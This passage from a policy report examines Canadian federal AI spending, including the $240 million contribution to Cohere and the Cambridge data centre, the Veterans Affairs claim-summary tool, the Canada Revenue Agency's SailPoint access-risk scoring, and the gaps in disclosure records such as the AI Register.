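If the government had bought shares instead, $240 million would have bought about 3% of Cohere at its 2024 valuation, which BetaKit converted to $7.6 billion in Canadian dollars. In October 2026 the company was raising money at a valuation of $35.7 billion, and 3% of that is about $1.1 billion. The government's shares would have been worth less than this, because Cohere has since issued new shares to other investors, but probably still several times the original $240 million. Ministers didn't know in 2024 that the valuation would rise, and investors may yet lower it. A contribution also suits a government that mainly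 wants a particular project to go ahead, because the government can tie payments to the project's costs.

### The Cambridge data centre

The data centre is in Cambridge, Ontario, about a 90-minute drive west of Toronto. A joint venture holds the site. Its members are Related Digital, a US data-centre developer; TowerBrook Capital Partners, an international investment firm; and Ascent, a data-centre operator. CoreWeave leases space from the venture and sells compute to Cohere.

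CPP Investments, which manages the Canada Pension Plan's money, and Deutsche Bank each lent $225 million for a construction loan to expand the site by 54 megawatts (CPP Investments, 2025). CPP Investments described the tenant only as an AI cloud provider, but *CPP Investments, Deutsche Bank provide financing for JV* (Shih, 2025) identified it as CoreWeave. The pension fund expects repayment, operates at arm's length from the government and is not listed in the published breakdown of the $831 million.

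The size of the expansion is uncertain. Related Digital had earlier given a figure of 64 megawatts for a project in the same city, according to BeBeez's *Canadian pension fund invests $225m in expansion of Canadian data center* (2025). The $450 million loan is well short of the cost of the "multi-billion dollar" centre ministers promised. Most of the difference is presumably the cost of Nvidia's chips, which CoreWeave would have to finance separately.

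The centre appears to have opened. Baxtel's *CoreWeave*, an entry in an industry directory, lists the site as fully operational, built in 2025, with Cohere as a customer. A second entry, Baxtel's *Related Digital TOR1*, dates the delivery of the expansion to summer 2025, but CoStar's *CPP Investments, Deutsche Bank put up $450 million*, a property-news report on the loan, put completion of the former BlackBerry data centre's conversion a year later. Both could be right if the developer handed over part of the building first. The directory entries are weaker evidence than a dated announcement from CoreWeave, Cohere or the government would be, but they fit the original promise of a 2025 opening.

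There is less evidence about who uses the centre. In March 2025 the government said that access to more domestic compute would help other Canadian AI firms grow, and Hemmadi reported that other companies would be able to buy processing power from CoreWeave there. Baxtel names only Cohere. The French cloud company OVHcloud is a tenant in another part of the building but not a customer of CoreWeave's. In a November 2026 statement on its Canadian investments, Cohere highlighted a $309 million computing deal with the telecommunications company Bell and didn't mention Cambridge.

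The industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) also had to assess the project's environmental effects. It acknowledged in a public statement, *Strategic Response Fund*, that the project may indirectly increase greenhouse gas emissions because AI computing uses so much energy. The size of any increase depends on where the data centre gets its electricity.

### The case for the deal and the objections

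The government mainly argued that Canada lacked computing power. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told The Logic in early 2025 that the company didn't train its models in Canada because it couldn't get the computing power there. It had used American infrastructure, including Google's. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, said a Canadian centre would also help with "data sovereignty", or keeping data under Canadian control, which matters most to customers in heavily regulated industries.

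Canadian data-centre operators objected that federal money would support a US rival. Dan Shannon, who writes a blog critical of data-centre projects, argued in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (2026) that the US CLOUD Act could compel CoreWeave, as an American company, to hand over data it stores in Canada.

A senior government official told Hemmadi that the choice of operator was up to Cohere, and Frosst said the company had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process. One reason may be that CoreWeave's arrangement with Nvidia gave it "first access" to new chips, according to an internal industry department document cited by Shannon. If so, Cohere gave up Canadian control of the machines to get better ones sooner. The government official expected later projects in the program to favour Canadian compute suppliers.

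The severity of the CLOUD Act problem depends on what Cohere does in Cambridge. A US order for a model's training text would probably harm few Canadians, since much of that text comes from public sources. An order for a bank's internal documents would be much more serious. Replacing CoreWeave with a Canadian operator wouldn't remove the risk completely, because Cohere has offices in the United States and, by Shannon's account of the law, could face such orders too.

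The complaint from Canadian operators looks stronger in hindsight. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reports that Cohere, Bell and two other Canadian companies agreed in June 2026 to build AI infrastructure in Canada. The deal shows domestic firms could supply Cohere by mid-2026, but it doesn't prove they could have done so when Cohere chose CoreWeave.

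Freeland said at the announcement that the investment was meant "to attract private capital" and to cut red tape, according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). Her main argument, about private capital, is sound but limited. A lender is more willing to finance a data centre that already has customers, and the federal contribution helped Cohere commit to being one.

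Nobody has shown that the centre needed the subsidy. CPP Investments described demand for large data centres around Toronto as "strong" when it made its loan, which suggests that the developers might have found a tenant anyway. But CoreWeave might have built elsewhere without Cohere's commitment. To settle the question, the government would have to publish the evidence it used to decide that the project would not go ahead without federal help.

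The deal also put about a third of the $700 million set aside for the AI Compute Challenge into one company. The official defended this by saying that Cohere was the only Canadian AI firm big enough to justify a new facility by itself, and that the deal was likely to be a one-off in size and structure. The official also said the government wanted Cohere to stay Canadian. This is a reasonable case for choosing Cohere if the aim was to bring in a large foreign investor quickly, but a less convincing one for spending so much of the program this way, because smaller firms could have bought compute together or through a Canadian supplier.

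Governments usually cite commercial confidentiality to defend leaving terms like these unpublished. That could justify withholding a revenue threshold for repayment, since it might reveal Cohere's forecasts to competitors. But competitors seem unlikely to gain anything from learning how much of the $240 million is repayable, and taxpayers need that number to know what the deal may cost.

### Cohere as a government supplier

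Cohere also sells software to the government. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, is paying it $339,000 for a one-year licence that began in November 2025. The $240 million contribution is about 700 times as large. The licence deal was Cohere's first publicly disclosed federal contract, according to Hemmadi.

The licence lets the department use Command A in CANChat, an AI assistant that the government began developing in 2023. Public servants can use it to draft emails and memos, do research or analyze data. By February 2026, about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up, and Shared Services planned to start offering it to the rest of the public service by the end of March.

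The fee works out to roughly $29 a year for each of those users. It is a flat fee for one copy of the model and doesn't cover the government-approved computers in Canada on which Shared Services runs it. Users can also choose other models, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5. The department recommends Cohere's model for generating text and running AI agents, and notes that it works in both English and French.

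The government has other dealings with the company:

- In August 2025 the two sides signed a non-binding memorandum to explore uses of Cohere's technology in federal departments. Solomon later said of such memorandums that they "are leading toward contracts", and the CANChat licence began three months after this one.
- The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, has had a contract with Cohere. It has refused to disclose the details, citing national security.
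- ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarizes parliamentary committee meetings, uses Cohere's Command R+ along with other models, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*.

A government that finances a company and also buys from it has a reason to favour that company. Mahal raised this problem in Q-935, his separate question about Cohere. The evidence of favouritism so far is mixed. CANChat offers models from Cohere's competitors, and Cohere was not on the short list of suppliers that Shared Services approved after a 2025 competition for AI office tools. But Shared Services said in a memo that The Logic obtained that it would reopen the process to other vendors, "including Cohere".

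Cohere has also lobbied for government support and business. The Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian non-profit newsroom, reported in June 2025 that the company had spent about $1 million since 2023 lobbying policy makers in Canada, the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom. Because the figure covers all four places, it doesn't show how much Cohere spent seeking the federal contribution. Lobbying is legal and common among companies seeking government business.

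### Ownership and finances since the agreement

After Cohere signed the agreement, investors valued it at US$6.8 billion in August 2025, according to CP24's *Ottawa signs agreement with Toronto based artificial intelligence company* (2025). In April 2026, it announced plans to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that had moved from building its own leading models to making software that helps organizations use AI.

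Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their merger agreement on September 16, 2026. Cohere (2026) described both companies as providers of "secure, sovereign AI" for governments and regulated industries. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the merged company keeps the Cohere name and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. News reports valued the deal at about US$20 billion. It still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026).

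Much of the new money comes from Germany. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, was set to lead Cohere's next financing round once the merger was complete. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere's new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada* that the company was also considering adding compute in Canada. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, put the Schwarz investment at €500 million and Cohere's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) at US$240 million. Investors were valuing Cohere at roughly 100 times that revenue by October.

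The Canadian government then became a much larger backer of Cohere. On October 29, Carney announced a federal investment of up to $1.6 billion and said that under the agreement Cohere would stay Canadian and put at least $1.7 billion into new computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* that the investment is part of a round in which Cohere hopes to raise $7 billion, with Nvidia and Schwarz also taking part.

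This time the government is buying a stake. It signalled this change in June 2026, when it published a plan to take shares in promising AI companies (Bloomberg Government, *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups*, 2026). An investment of $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of Cohere if the $35.7 billion valuation includes the new money, or about 3.7% if the full $7 billion is added to it. Unlike the 2025 contribution, the stake will gain value if the company does.

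Cohere's promises to Canada have also grown, though some of them probably overlap. In November 2026, it said it expected to invest more than $4 billion in research and AI infrastructure in the country and create more than 1,500 jobs by 2031. Cohere counts investment from 2024 on, so the $4 billion may include the $725 million project that the government had already helped finance and the $1.7 billion that Carney announced.

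Cohere also does not depend on Cambridge for its computing power. Besides the Bell deal, it has a five-year contract with Boost Run for dedicated AI chips, worth $525.6 million (probably in US dollars), according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. If Cohere eventually moves its work out of Cambridge, the 2025 agreement will still have years to run. The public record does not show whether such a move, or a change of ownership, would require Cohere to repay any of the $240 million.

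## What federal institutions bought with the remaining $241 million

Without the payroll contract and the Cohere contribution, about $241 million of the May 2026 total remains. National Defence, the Canada Revenue Agency and Veterans Affairs reported $138.7 million of it, leaving about $102 million for all other institutions combined. The purchases include software for summarizing medical files, checking who has access to internal computer systems, drawing maps and drafting emails.

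### Who spent it

The table uses the figures in The Canadian Press story, as CJME carried it. A dash marks a number the reporters did not give.

| Institution | Value ($ million) | Contracts | Products named, with value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence | 83.7 | 104 | Ecopia mapping software (6.3) |
| Canada Revenue Agency | 29.9 | – | SailPoint analytics (17.5) |
| Veterans Affairs | 25.1 | – | Medical-record summaries (nearly all) |
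| All others | about 102 | – | Microsoft Copilot at the Bank of Canada (12.1), AI.Fish at Fisheries and Oceans (1.27) |

The Ecopia deal is nearly eight times the size of National Defence's average contract. The reporters named no product or supplier for the department's other 103 contracts, which total $77.4 million, so their story gives the least detail about the largest buyer. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister responsible for the public service, lists National Defence among the departments that have explored AI tools to help black out parts of documents before releasing them under access-to-information law.

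The National Research Council, the government's research and development agency, reported 61 contracts, and Innovation Canada reported 38. The reporters gave no value for the council's contracts, but the council ranked below the revenue agency, which was fourth by value with $29.9 million. The council's contracts were therefore worth at most about $490,000 each on average. The revenue agency seems to sign larger contracts. It was not among the three institutions with the most contracts, so it had at most 38, worth at least $787,000 each on average.

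The $102 million for everyone else includes any spending that Public Services and Procurement Canada and Innovation Canada reported outside their two large agreements. Roughly $62 million of the $241 million went to products with published values. The story has little detail on what the other $179 million bought.

### Summaries of veterans' medical records

Veterans Affairs told Parliament that its tool generates "claim summaries, reducing document page volume for disability adjudicators", who decide whether a veteran qualifies for benefits. The description matches the department's Claim Summary Tool, which employees began using on February 17, 2026, three weeks before the end of the period the total covers. The department says it developed the tool itself, so the $25 million presumably went to outside firms that helped build or run it.

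The department hopes the tool will speed up a slow process. Applications for disability benefits rose 92% between 2015–16 and 2024–25, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Welcome Package for the Deputy Minister* (2026), briefing notes for its new top official. The department aims to decide 80% of first applications within 16 weeks. In 2024–25 it met that deadline for 47%, down from 69% the year before.

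Veterans Affairs Canada has published answers to veterans' questions about the tool. Together with the public notice of Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), a federal questionnaire about the risks of automated systems, they describe these steps:

1. The tool scans the veteran's application, medical records and service documents.
2. It picks out key details and arranges them in a structured summary, with links to the original documents.
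3. An employee reads the summary. If it supports a favourable decision, the employee can approve the claim without reviewing every document.
4. If the employee can't approve the claim from the summary, he or she reviews the entire file before deciding.
5. The department sends a decision letter, which includes a note that AI helped to process the application.

For now the department uses the tool only for first applications for two benefits, the Disability Pension and Pain and Suffering Compensation.

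The department stresses that the tool "does not make decisions", and a person does approve or refuse every claim. But when an employee approves a claim in step 3, software has chosen the evidence that the employee read. The effect of a mistake depends on which way it points:

| Mistake in the summary | What the employee does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Omits evidence needed for approval | Reviews the whole file | The right decision, but no time saved |
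| Omits evidence of how severe the condition is | May approve from the summary | The veteran may receive too little |
| Omits evidence against the claim, or invents support for it | May approve from the summary | The government may pay a claim it should have refused |
| Wrongly reports evidence against the claim | Reviews the whole file | Depends on whether the employee notices the mistake |

The full manual review is a strong safeguard against the first mistake, the one veterans are most likely to worry about, but it doesn't help with the second. The amount of Pain and Suffering Compensation depends on how disabled the veteran is, so a veteran whose summary left out a specialist's report could win the claim and still be underpaid. The veteran could still seek a review or appeal as usual, but would first have to realize that something was missing.

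In the last row, the employee reads a misleading summary before opening the file. People tend to stick with a first impression, so the manual review may be less independent than it would be without the tool. The links should help, since the employee can compare each statement with its source document.

The summary also becomes part of the veteran's official file, and veterans can request a copy from the department's access-to-information office. They can probably best find omissions by checking the summary against their own records, though few are likely to request a copy after an approval. To protect privacy, the department keeps the information on its own systems in Canada. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool*, a public guide, says that the tool does not learn from or reuse personal information.

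#### Whether it works

The department says that it "successfully tested" the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it. This is a sensible design because it measures the effect on veterans' claims, and even a clearly written summary could leave out a decisive fact. But the department's public answers give no results, such as the number of files tested, how often the decisions differed, which decisions favoured the veteran or how much time employees saved. Readers would also need to know how often two employees disagree after reading the same full file. If they disagree on 5% of claims, a 5% difference between decisions with and without the tool would not be alarming.

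The Government of Canada (2025) requires departments to publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, for automated systems above the lowest impact level. Such a review would be a good place to publish these numbers.

The time saved depends mostly on how many claims employees can approve from the summary alone. Let *T* be the time for a full review, *s* the time to read the summary and *p* the share of claims that employees approve from it. The average time per claim is then

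*s* + (1 − *p*) × *T*,

compared with *T* without the tool. The tool saves time only if *p* is greater than *s* ÷ *T*. Suppose a full review takes two hours and reading the summary takes 20 minutes. Employees would have to approve more than one claim in six from the summary for the department to come out ahead. If they approved half that way, the average would fall from 120 minutes to 80. (These times are invented, and the formula assumes that reading the summary doesn't shorten the full review that follows. If it does, the tool saves more.)

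Veterans Affairs processed claims faster over the winter, probably with little help from the tool. Between September 2025 and March 10, 2026, the backlog fell from 19,641 claims to 12,202, and the share of decisions that met the 16-week standard rose from 24.9% to 56.9%. In its briefing notes, the department credits sustained overtime. A limited group of employees had used the tool for only the last three weeks of that period, and the department planned to finish the rollout by the end of April. Any later comparison will also have to account for permanent funding for about 300 employees, which began in 2026–27.

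The US Department of Veterans Affairs has gone further with automation, using a different tool. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that VA employees said the tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Their accounts don't establish an error rate, and the American tool may fail in ways the Canadian one does not.

The American department's accuracy figures are mainly useful for showing how much an accuracy rate depends on what is counted. Officials told lawmakers that accuracy was over 94%, according to Government Executive (2026), a news site about the US government. That rate is for individual issues within claims. When the department counted a claim as accurate only if every issue in it was right, the rate was 83.31%. The difference is roughly what one would expect if each claim had three issues and mistakes fell at random, since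 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.83. A Canadian application contains about two claims on average. At 94% accuracy per claim, an application with two claims would have an 88% chance of being entirely right.

Both American rates cover the department's decisions in general, so they don't measure how well its automated tool works. In a statement on the use of AI for these claims, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal programs for Congress, stressed high-quality data and trained staff. Veterans Affairs Canada will need both too, since a summary can't include a missing or illegible record.

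### The revenue agency's "high-risk users"

In the description of the SailPoint contract, "high-risk users" almost certainly means people with accounts on the tax agency's internal systems, most of them employees, rather than taxpayers who might be audited.

SailPoint sells software that organizations use to control who can open which of their systems. SailPoint's *Identity Risk Score Configuration*, a help page for its IdentityIQ product, uses "high-risk users" to mean people whose access inside the customer's organization creates a risk. In a post to its customers, SailPoint described a machine-learning feature from April 2022 that "automatically flags identities for additional review by administrators", which is close to the revenue agency's description. IT World Canada reported that an earlier federal supply arrangement for SailPoint's software would help government clients "centrally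 govern access to applications and systems".

The Canada Revenue Agency has long had a use for such software. Its *Identity and Access Management*, a privacy assessment from about 2017, describes a system in which managers regularly review what their employees can access. The system covered staff of the revenue agency, the border agency and Shared Services Canada, and outside partners such as Revenu Québec, that province's tax authority. Taxpayers use a separate sign-in service, according to the revenue agency's *Authentication and Credential Management Services*.

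The 2017 system used another company's software, and the agency does not explain in these documents how it uses SailPoint's, so the conclusion about staff accounts is an inference, although a strong one. Some of the flagged users could be outside partners, but there is little reason to think any are ordinary taxpayers.

#### How the software flags someone

SailPoint offers at least two methods, and The Canadian Press did not report which the agency bought. In IdentityIQ, administrators give each role and permission a base score from 0 to 1,000. The software multiplies the score by a factor that reflects the circumstances, then weights and combines the results into one score per person. Suppose the role of approving tax refunds has a base score of 800, and administrators set a factor of 0.5 for employees whose access a manager has recently reviewed. Those employees would score 400 for the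 role, and an employee with no reduction would score 800. Hardly anyone would call this AI, because it is arithmetic that follows rules set by people.

The second method fits the words "machine learning-based analytics" better. SailPoint's *Identity Outliers* explains how the software compares each person's permissions with those of similar colleagues and gives unusual cases a score from 0 to 100. The software also shows the reasons for the score, such as permissions that fewer than 1% of people in the organization hold. An employee who moved from collections to auditing but kept the old permissions would be a typical case. An administrator can dismiss the flag or start a formal review of whether the person still needs the access.

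This human review is the main safeguard for employees. Unusual access often has an innocent explanation. For example, the only specialist in an area of tax law will have permissions that nobody else needs. But if a reviewer carelessly dismisses an alert, the mistake can last, because the software won't flag the same person again unless their permissions change significantly.

The method also has two gaps. If a whole team has too much access, nobody on it looks unusual. Because the software examines the permissions people hold, it also would not flag an employee who misuses normal access to look up a neighbour's tax return. Catching that would require a record of what employees open. The agency's 2017 assessment mentions internal fraud as a possible result of someone altering taxpayer data, so these gaps could affect the public even though the software scores staff.

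SailPoint's two help pages explain the scores but contain no error rates, and The Canadian Press reported no results from the agency. The most useful number would be the share of flagged accounts for which managers then reduced access. If managers left nearly all of that access in place, the software would be creating work without removing much risk.

Besides the SailPoint contract, the Canada Revenue Agency reported $12.4 million in spending, some of which may be for programming tools. In a tender notice titled *GenAI Coding Assistant*, the agency asked suppliers for an AI service to speed up its software development, with bids due on October 29, 2025. If it signed a contract before March 9, 2026, that contract belongs in the total.

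### Satellite maps and fishing video

The Ecopia and AI.Fish products both turn images into records that people would otherwise make by hand. National Defence described Ecopia's product as "mapping software that identifies land features and objects from satellite imagery". Such software usually assigns each small patch of an image to a category such as building, road, water or forest, then outlines patches of the same category and saves each outline as a shape with geographic coordinates. Analysts can load the shapes into a digital map, measure them or compare them with an older version to see what has changed.

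The department's description suggests map-making, although "objects" could mean anything from houses to vehicles. Mistakes would matter more with vehicles, because someone might act on a single detection.

A buyer judging such software needs to know how much it misses and how much it marks wrongly. If an area contains 1,000 buildings and the software marks 950, of which 900 are real, it has found 90% of the buildings and about 5% of its marks are false. These two rates don't distinguish the mistakes that matter most to an army from minor ones. A bridge missing from the map could send a convoy the wrong way, while a badly drawn roof probably harms nobody. The software can also trace a road perfectly from an old image, even though a flood has since washed the road away. Checking important routes against a recent image would catch many of these errors.

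Fisheries and Oceans Canada paid $1.27 million for AI.Fish, which it described as "artificial intelligence‑assisted solutions for fishery management". The department named two uses, electronic monitoring and detecting "ghost gear", which is lost or abandoned fishing equipment that can go on trapping animals. In electronic monitoring, cameras on a fishing boat record the catch, and a reviewer on shore normally watches hours of video to count the fish and identify the species. AI can find when fish are on deck, suggest a species and keep a count, leaving the reviewer to check the uncertain parts.

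The obvious test for electronic monitoring is to compare the software's count with an expert's count from the same video. An overall accuracy rate would be misleading, because regulators often care most about rare species. Suppose a boat catches 10,000 fish, including 20 from a protected species, and the software mistakes ten of those 20 for a common one. Overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the software has missed half of the protected fish. A dirty lens or a crew member standing in front of the camera can also hide part of the catch, so the department would need people to check a random sample of the video as well as the parts the software marks as uncertain.

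The Canadian Press reported no accuracy figures, time savings or checking procedures for either product.

### Copilot and other office software

The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, signed a $12.1 million agreement with Microsoft to introduce Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, documents and meeting notes that the employee has permission to open. It then passes the relevant parts and the question to a large language model, which writes an answer or a draft.

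The agreement may cover more than Copilot. Microsoft launched the product for businesses in 2023 at US$30 per user a month, or about C$500 a year. At that price, $12.1 million would buy about 24,000 licences for one year or 4,800 for five years. The central bank's workforce is in the low thousands, so the agreement probably runs for many years or includes other software and services. If it includes other software and services, counting its full value overstates AI spending, as with the payroll contract but on a smaller scale.

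If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, a Copilot licence covers its $500 price by saving ten minutes a week. The harm from mistakes is harder to estimate. Copilot can leave out a qualification when it summarizes a report, or write a plausible sentence that none of the documents support. It can also expose sensitive information. Copilot only retrieves files that an employee already has permission to open, but many organizations have files that far too many employees can open, and a good search tool makes those files much easier to find. At a central bank, they might include drafts about an interest-rate decision that could move financial markets.

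The Canadian Press did not report whether the Bank had measured the time saved or the errors. Surveying employees about how much time they think they save is the easiest method, but a weak one. Timing similar tasks with and without Copilot, and checking both sets of work for errors, would be a better measure.

Most of the other office tools cost much less, including ChatGPT subscriptions and Wordly, which provides live captions and transcripts. Even the Cohere licence for CANChat costs less than 3% as much as the Bank's agreement with Microsoft.

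Other institutions use AI in work closer to decisions about the public. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Employment and Social Development Canada uses it to help recalculate Employment Insurance claims and to identify possible abuse of Old Age Security, the public pension. The immigration department uses it to streamline routine, low-risk applications for temporary work permits, passports and temporary residency. The note doesn't include contract values, and the departments may have built some of these systems with their own staff, so it is unclear how much of the $102 million was spent on them.

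These uses carry different risks from an office assistant. A person wrongly flagged for benefit abuse could face an investigation or a delayed payment, so the number of false alarms matters at least as much as the number of real cases found. The Treasury Board note gives no error rates for any of these uses. It says GCTranslate, a federal translation tool launched in September 2025, is already improving speed and accuracy, but gives no figures for either.

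## What the total leaves out and which records could fill the gaps

At least six federal institutions gave no figures for the May 2026 total, according to the Canadian Press story that CJME carried. If each had reported as much as Veterans Affairs did ($25.1 million), the total would have been about $151 million (18%) higher. The missing amount is unknown and could be a small fraction of that or several times as much.

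### Why six institutions gave no figures

Two intelligence agencies said they do not share details beyond what is already public. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the electronic intelligence agency, cited national security, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism, cited its "mandate and specific operational requirements".

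Both agencies have a good reason to withhold product names, because an attacker who knows which software protects a network can buy a copy and practise attacking it. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa accepts that naming AI systems used against cyberattacks or for national security "may be contrary to the public interest". But a single dollar figure covering three years of contracts would reveal very little about what either agency can do. National Defence also does secret work, and it reported the value of its contracts, though it may have left out classified ones.

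CBC/Radio-Canada said that the Access to Information Act protected the value of its AI contracts, except those it had put out to public tender. The act governs requests from the public for government records, not questions from MPs like Mahal's, although institutions usually follow its principles when they answer MPs. The broadcaster competes with private companies, and publishing the price of one negotiated contract could weaken its position with the next supplier. That is a poor reason for withholding the total value of its AI contracts, unless there are so few that a reader could work out the individual prices. The Bank of Canada, another Crown corporation, disclosed the value of its Copilot agreement.

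The RCMP (the national police force), Natural Resources Canada, and Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada were among the institutions that said they could not provide the information because they don't track it in a central database. The reporters did not name the others.

This probably describes their records accurately, but it doesn't justify giving no figures. Departments must publish their contracts worth more than $10,000, so all three know what they have bought. They lack a label showing which contracts involve AI, and adding one means reading thousands of descriptions or asking every branch. With 45 days to reply, they could still have listed the contracts they knew about and marked the list as incomplete. The RCMP certainly knew of some AI uses. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that in 2024 the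 RCMP confirmed it had used AI to identify child sexual abuse material and had used face matching on lawfully obtained internal data.

The central government had no better records. In The Canadian Press' *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* (2025), Kara Beckles, the Treasury Board's executive director of privacy and responsible data, said there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI. She said there were "a handful of projects in every department", at least among the medium and larger ones. Some of the institutions that did answer Mahal probably missed projects too.

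### Software the government builds itself

A contract list leaves out the salaries of public servants who build AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems in the federal AI Register, the government's public list of where and how its institutions use AI. It found that institutions had developed 43.3% of the systems in-house and outside vendors had developed 38.1%. Another 6.1% were open-source.

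These percentages are based on the number of systems, not spending, and some of the in-house systems are probably small. Many also run on cloud services or models that the government buys, so part of their cost may appear in the $831 million. The part left out can still be large. For example, ten employees who each cost $150,000 a year in salary and benefits might spend two years building an assistant on a model that their department licenses for $300,000. The answer to Q-937 would include the licence fee but not the $3 million in staff costs.

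The June 2026 briefing note from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists under AI a small project that a search for payments to AI companies would miss. The Secretariat and the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees, used an open-source tool called Blawx to turn the Access to Information Act into computer-readable rules. The original cost was $90,000 for the school's own resources, and the school ended up absorbing it.

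### Published contracts

The best public source for costs is proactive disclosure, the routine publication of federal contracts. A typical entry, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Contract Details* for a software licence that began in April 2025, lists the supplier, a one-line description, the contract's dates, its original and current values (both $44,401.50) and how the department chose the supplier. These are most of the fields Mahal requested in part (a) of Q-937, and anyone can look them up without an MP's help.

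The entry has no field for AI, so a reader has to guess from the wording whether a contract involves AI. Searching for the letters "AI" anywhere in the text would return this contract, which has no evident connection to AI, because its description includes the word "maintenance". Searching only titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss some contracts that do involve AI. For example, the government paid for a contract worth about $1.48 million with Lemay.ai, an Ottawa company, titled *Information Management System Leveraging Cognitive Search for In-Service Support* on CanadaBuys, the federal tendering site. "Cognitive search" is a trade term for search software that uses AI to interpret a question.

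Despite these problems, published contracts could partly fill the gap left by the RCMP and the two departments. A researcher could look for their contracts with companies that sell mainly AI, then add any others whose descriptions clearly show they were for AI. The result would be a minimum, because it would leave out purchases below $10,000 and AI features inside larger systems. The small purchases hardly affect a total in the hundreds of millions, but the AI features might affect it a great deal.

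### The AI Register

Shafqat Ali, the president of the Treasury Board, published the Register on November 28, 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it covers more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use, and some federal AI systems date back as far as 1994. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most do not appear in the Register, though some of those may have no AI to report.

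The Register lists each system's name, responsible institution, description, main users, developer and any vendor, status, data sources, and expected results. It also indicates whether the system uses personal information and whether users are notified about it, but it has no field for cost. It excludes AI built into "low-risk commercial products" such as virtual assistants, which may exclude tools like Microsoft Copilot. The May 2026 total therefore counts some purchases that are not in the Register but omits in-house work that is listed there.

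Das and colleagues found that about 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. About 44% were in development and 39% in production. Microsoft was the vendor for 46, more than any other company. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. One border-agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 collections of personal information, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags.

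Das and colleagues concluded from such gaps that the Register presents AI as reliable office equipment and obscures the human judgment needed to run it. Their counts are solid, but they may be wrong to treat so many of the gaps as deliberate. The Government of Canada (2025) released the Register as an early version to gather feedback. Officials assembled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to MPs and other existing documents, and warned that some entries were incomplete. Many fields may be blank because nobody had asked for that information before. The Register also loses a possible source whenever an institution tells an MP that it has no central record.

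The definition of AI matters here as much as it did for Q-937. Das and colleagues criticized the absence of Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications. The immigration department has long maintained that Chinook contains no AI. Even if that is correct, applicants have good reason to want to know how the tool affects their cases.

### Impact assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. Veterans Affairs filled in this questionnaire for its medical-record tool. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that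 could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

Most of the purchases in the $831 million are probably outside this definition, since tools like mapping software and meeting captions don't make decisions about people. The revenue agency's software for flagging "high-risk users" is a harder case. GCcollab's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Treasury Board presentation on a federal wiki, gives the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. The directive might therefore apply if a flag helps managers decide whether to investigate an employee, but it may not if they use the flag only to review the employee's computer access.

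The 2021 text of the Government of Canada's directive exempted national security systems and anything departments had developed or bought before April 2020, so the assessments could not supply what CSE and CSIS did not disclose.

An assessment covers a system's risks rather than its price, and because it is done before launch, it can't show how well the system works in use. The directive has a separate requirement for that, described in the presentation as a duty to "report publicly on system effectiveness and efficiency". Those reports should show how well systems work in use, which no other record does.

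### Following the veterans' tool through the records

The Claim Summary Tool at Veterans Affairs is a good test of whether a reader can connect a purchase's cost, purpose and results, because it is expensive, has a published impact assessment and supports decisions about benefits.

| Record | Cost | Purpose | Results | How the record identifies the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Q-937 | Nearly all of $25.1 million | Summarizing claims for adjudicators | Mahal did not ask | Contract file number |
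| Proactive disclosure | Value of each contract | One-line description | None | Procurement number and supplier |
| AI Register | No field | Full description | Expected results only | Register's own identifier |
| Impact assessment | Not its subject | Full description | None, since it precedes launch | Name of the tool |

A reader can connect the cost to the purpose only by matching the description in the answer to Q-937 with the one in Veterans Affairs Canada's assessment. To confirm the match, a reader would need the file number that Mahal requested, which should lead to the contract and its supplier. The supplier's name might then lead to an entry in the Register, which uses different identifiers for the systems.

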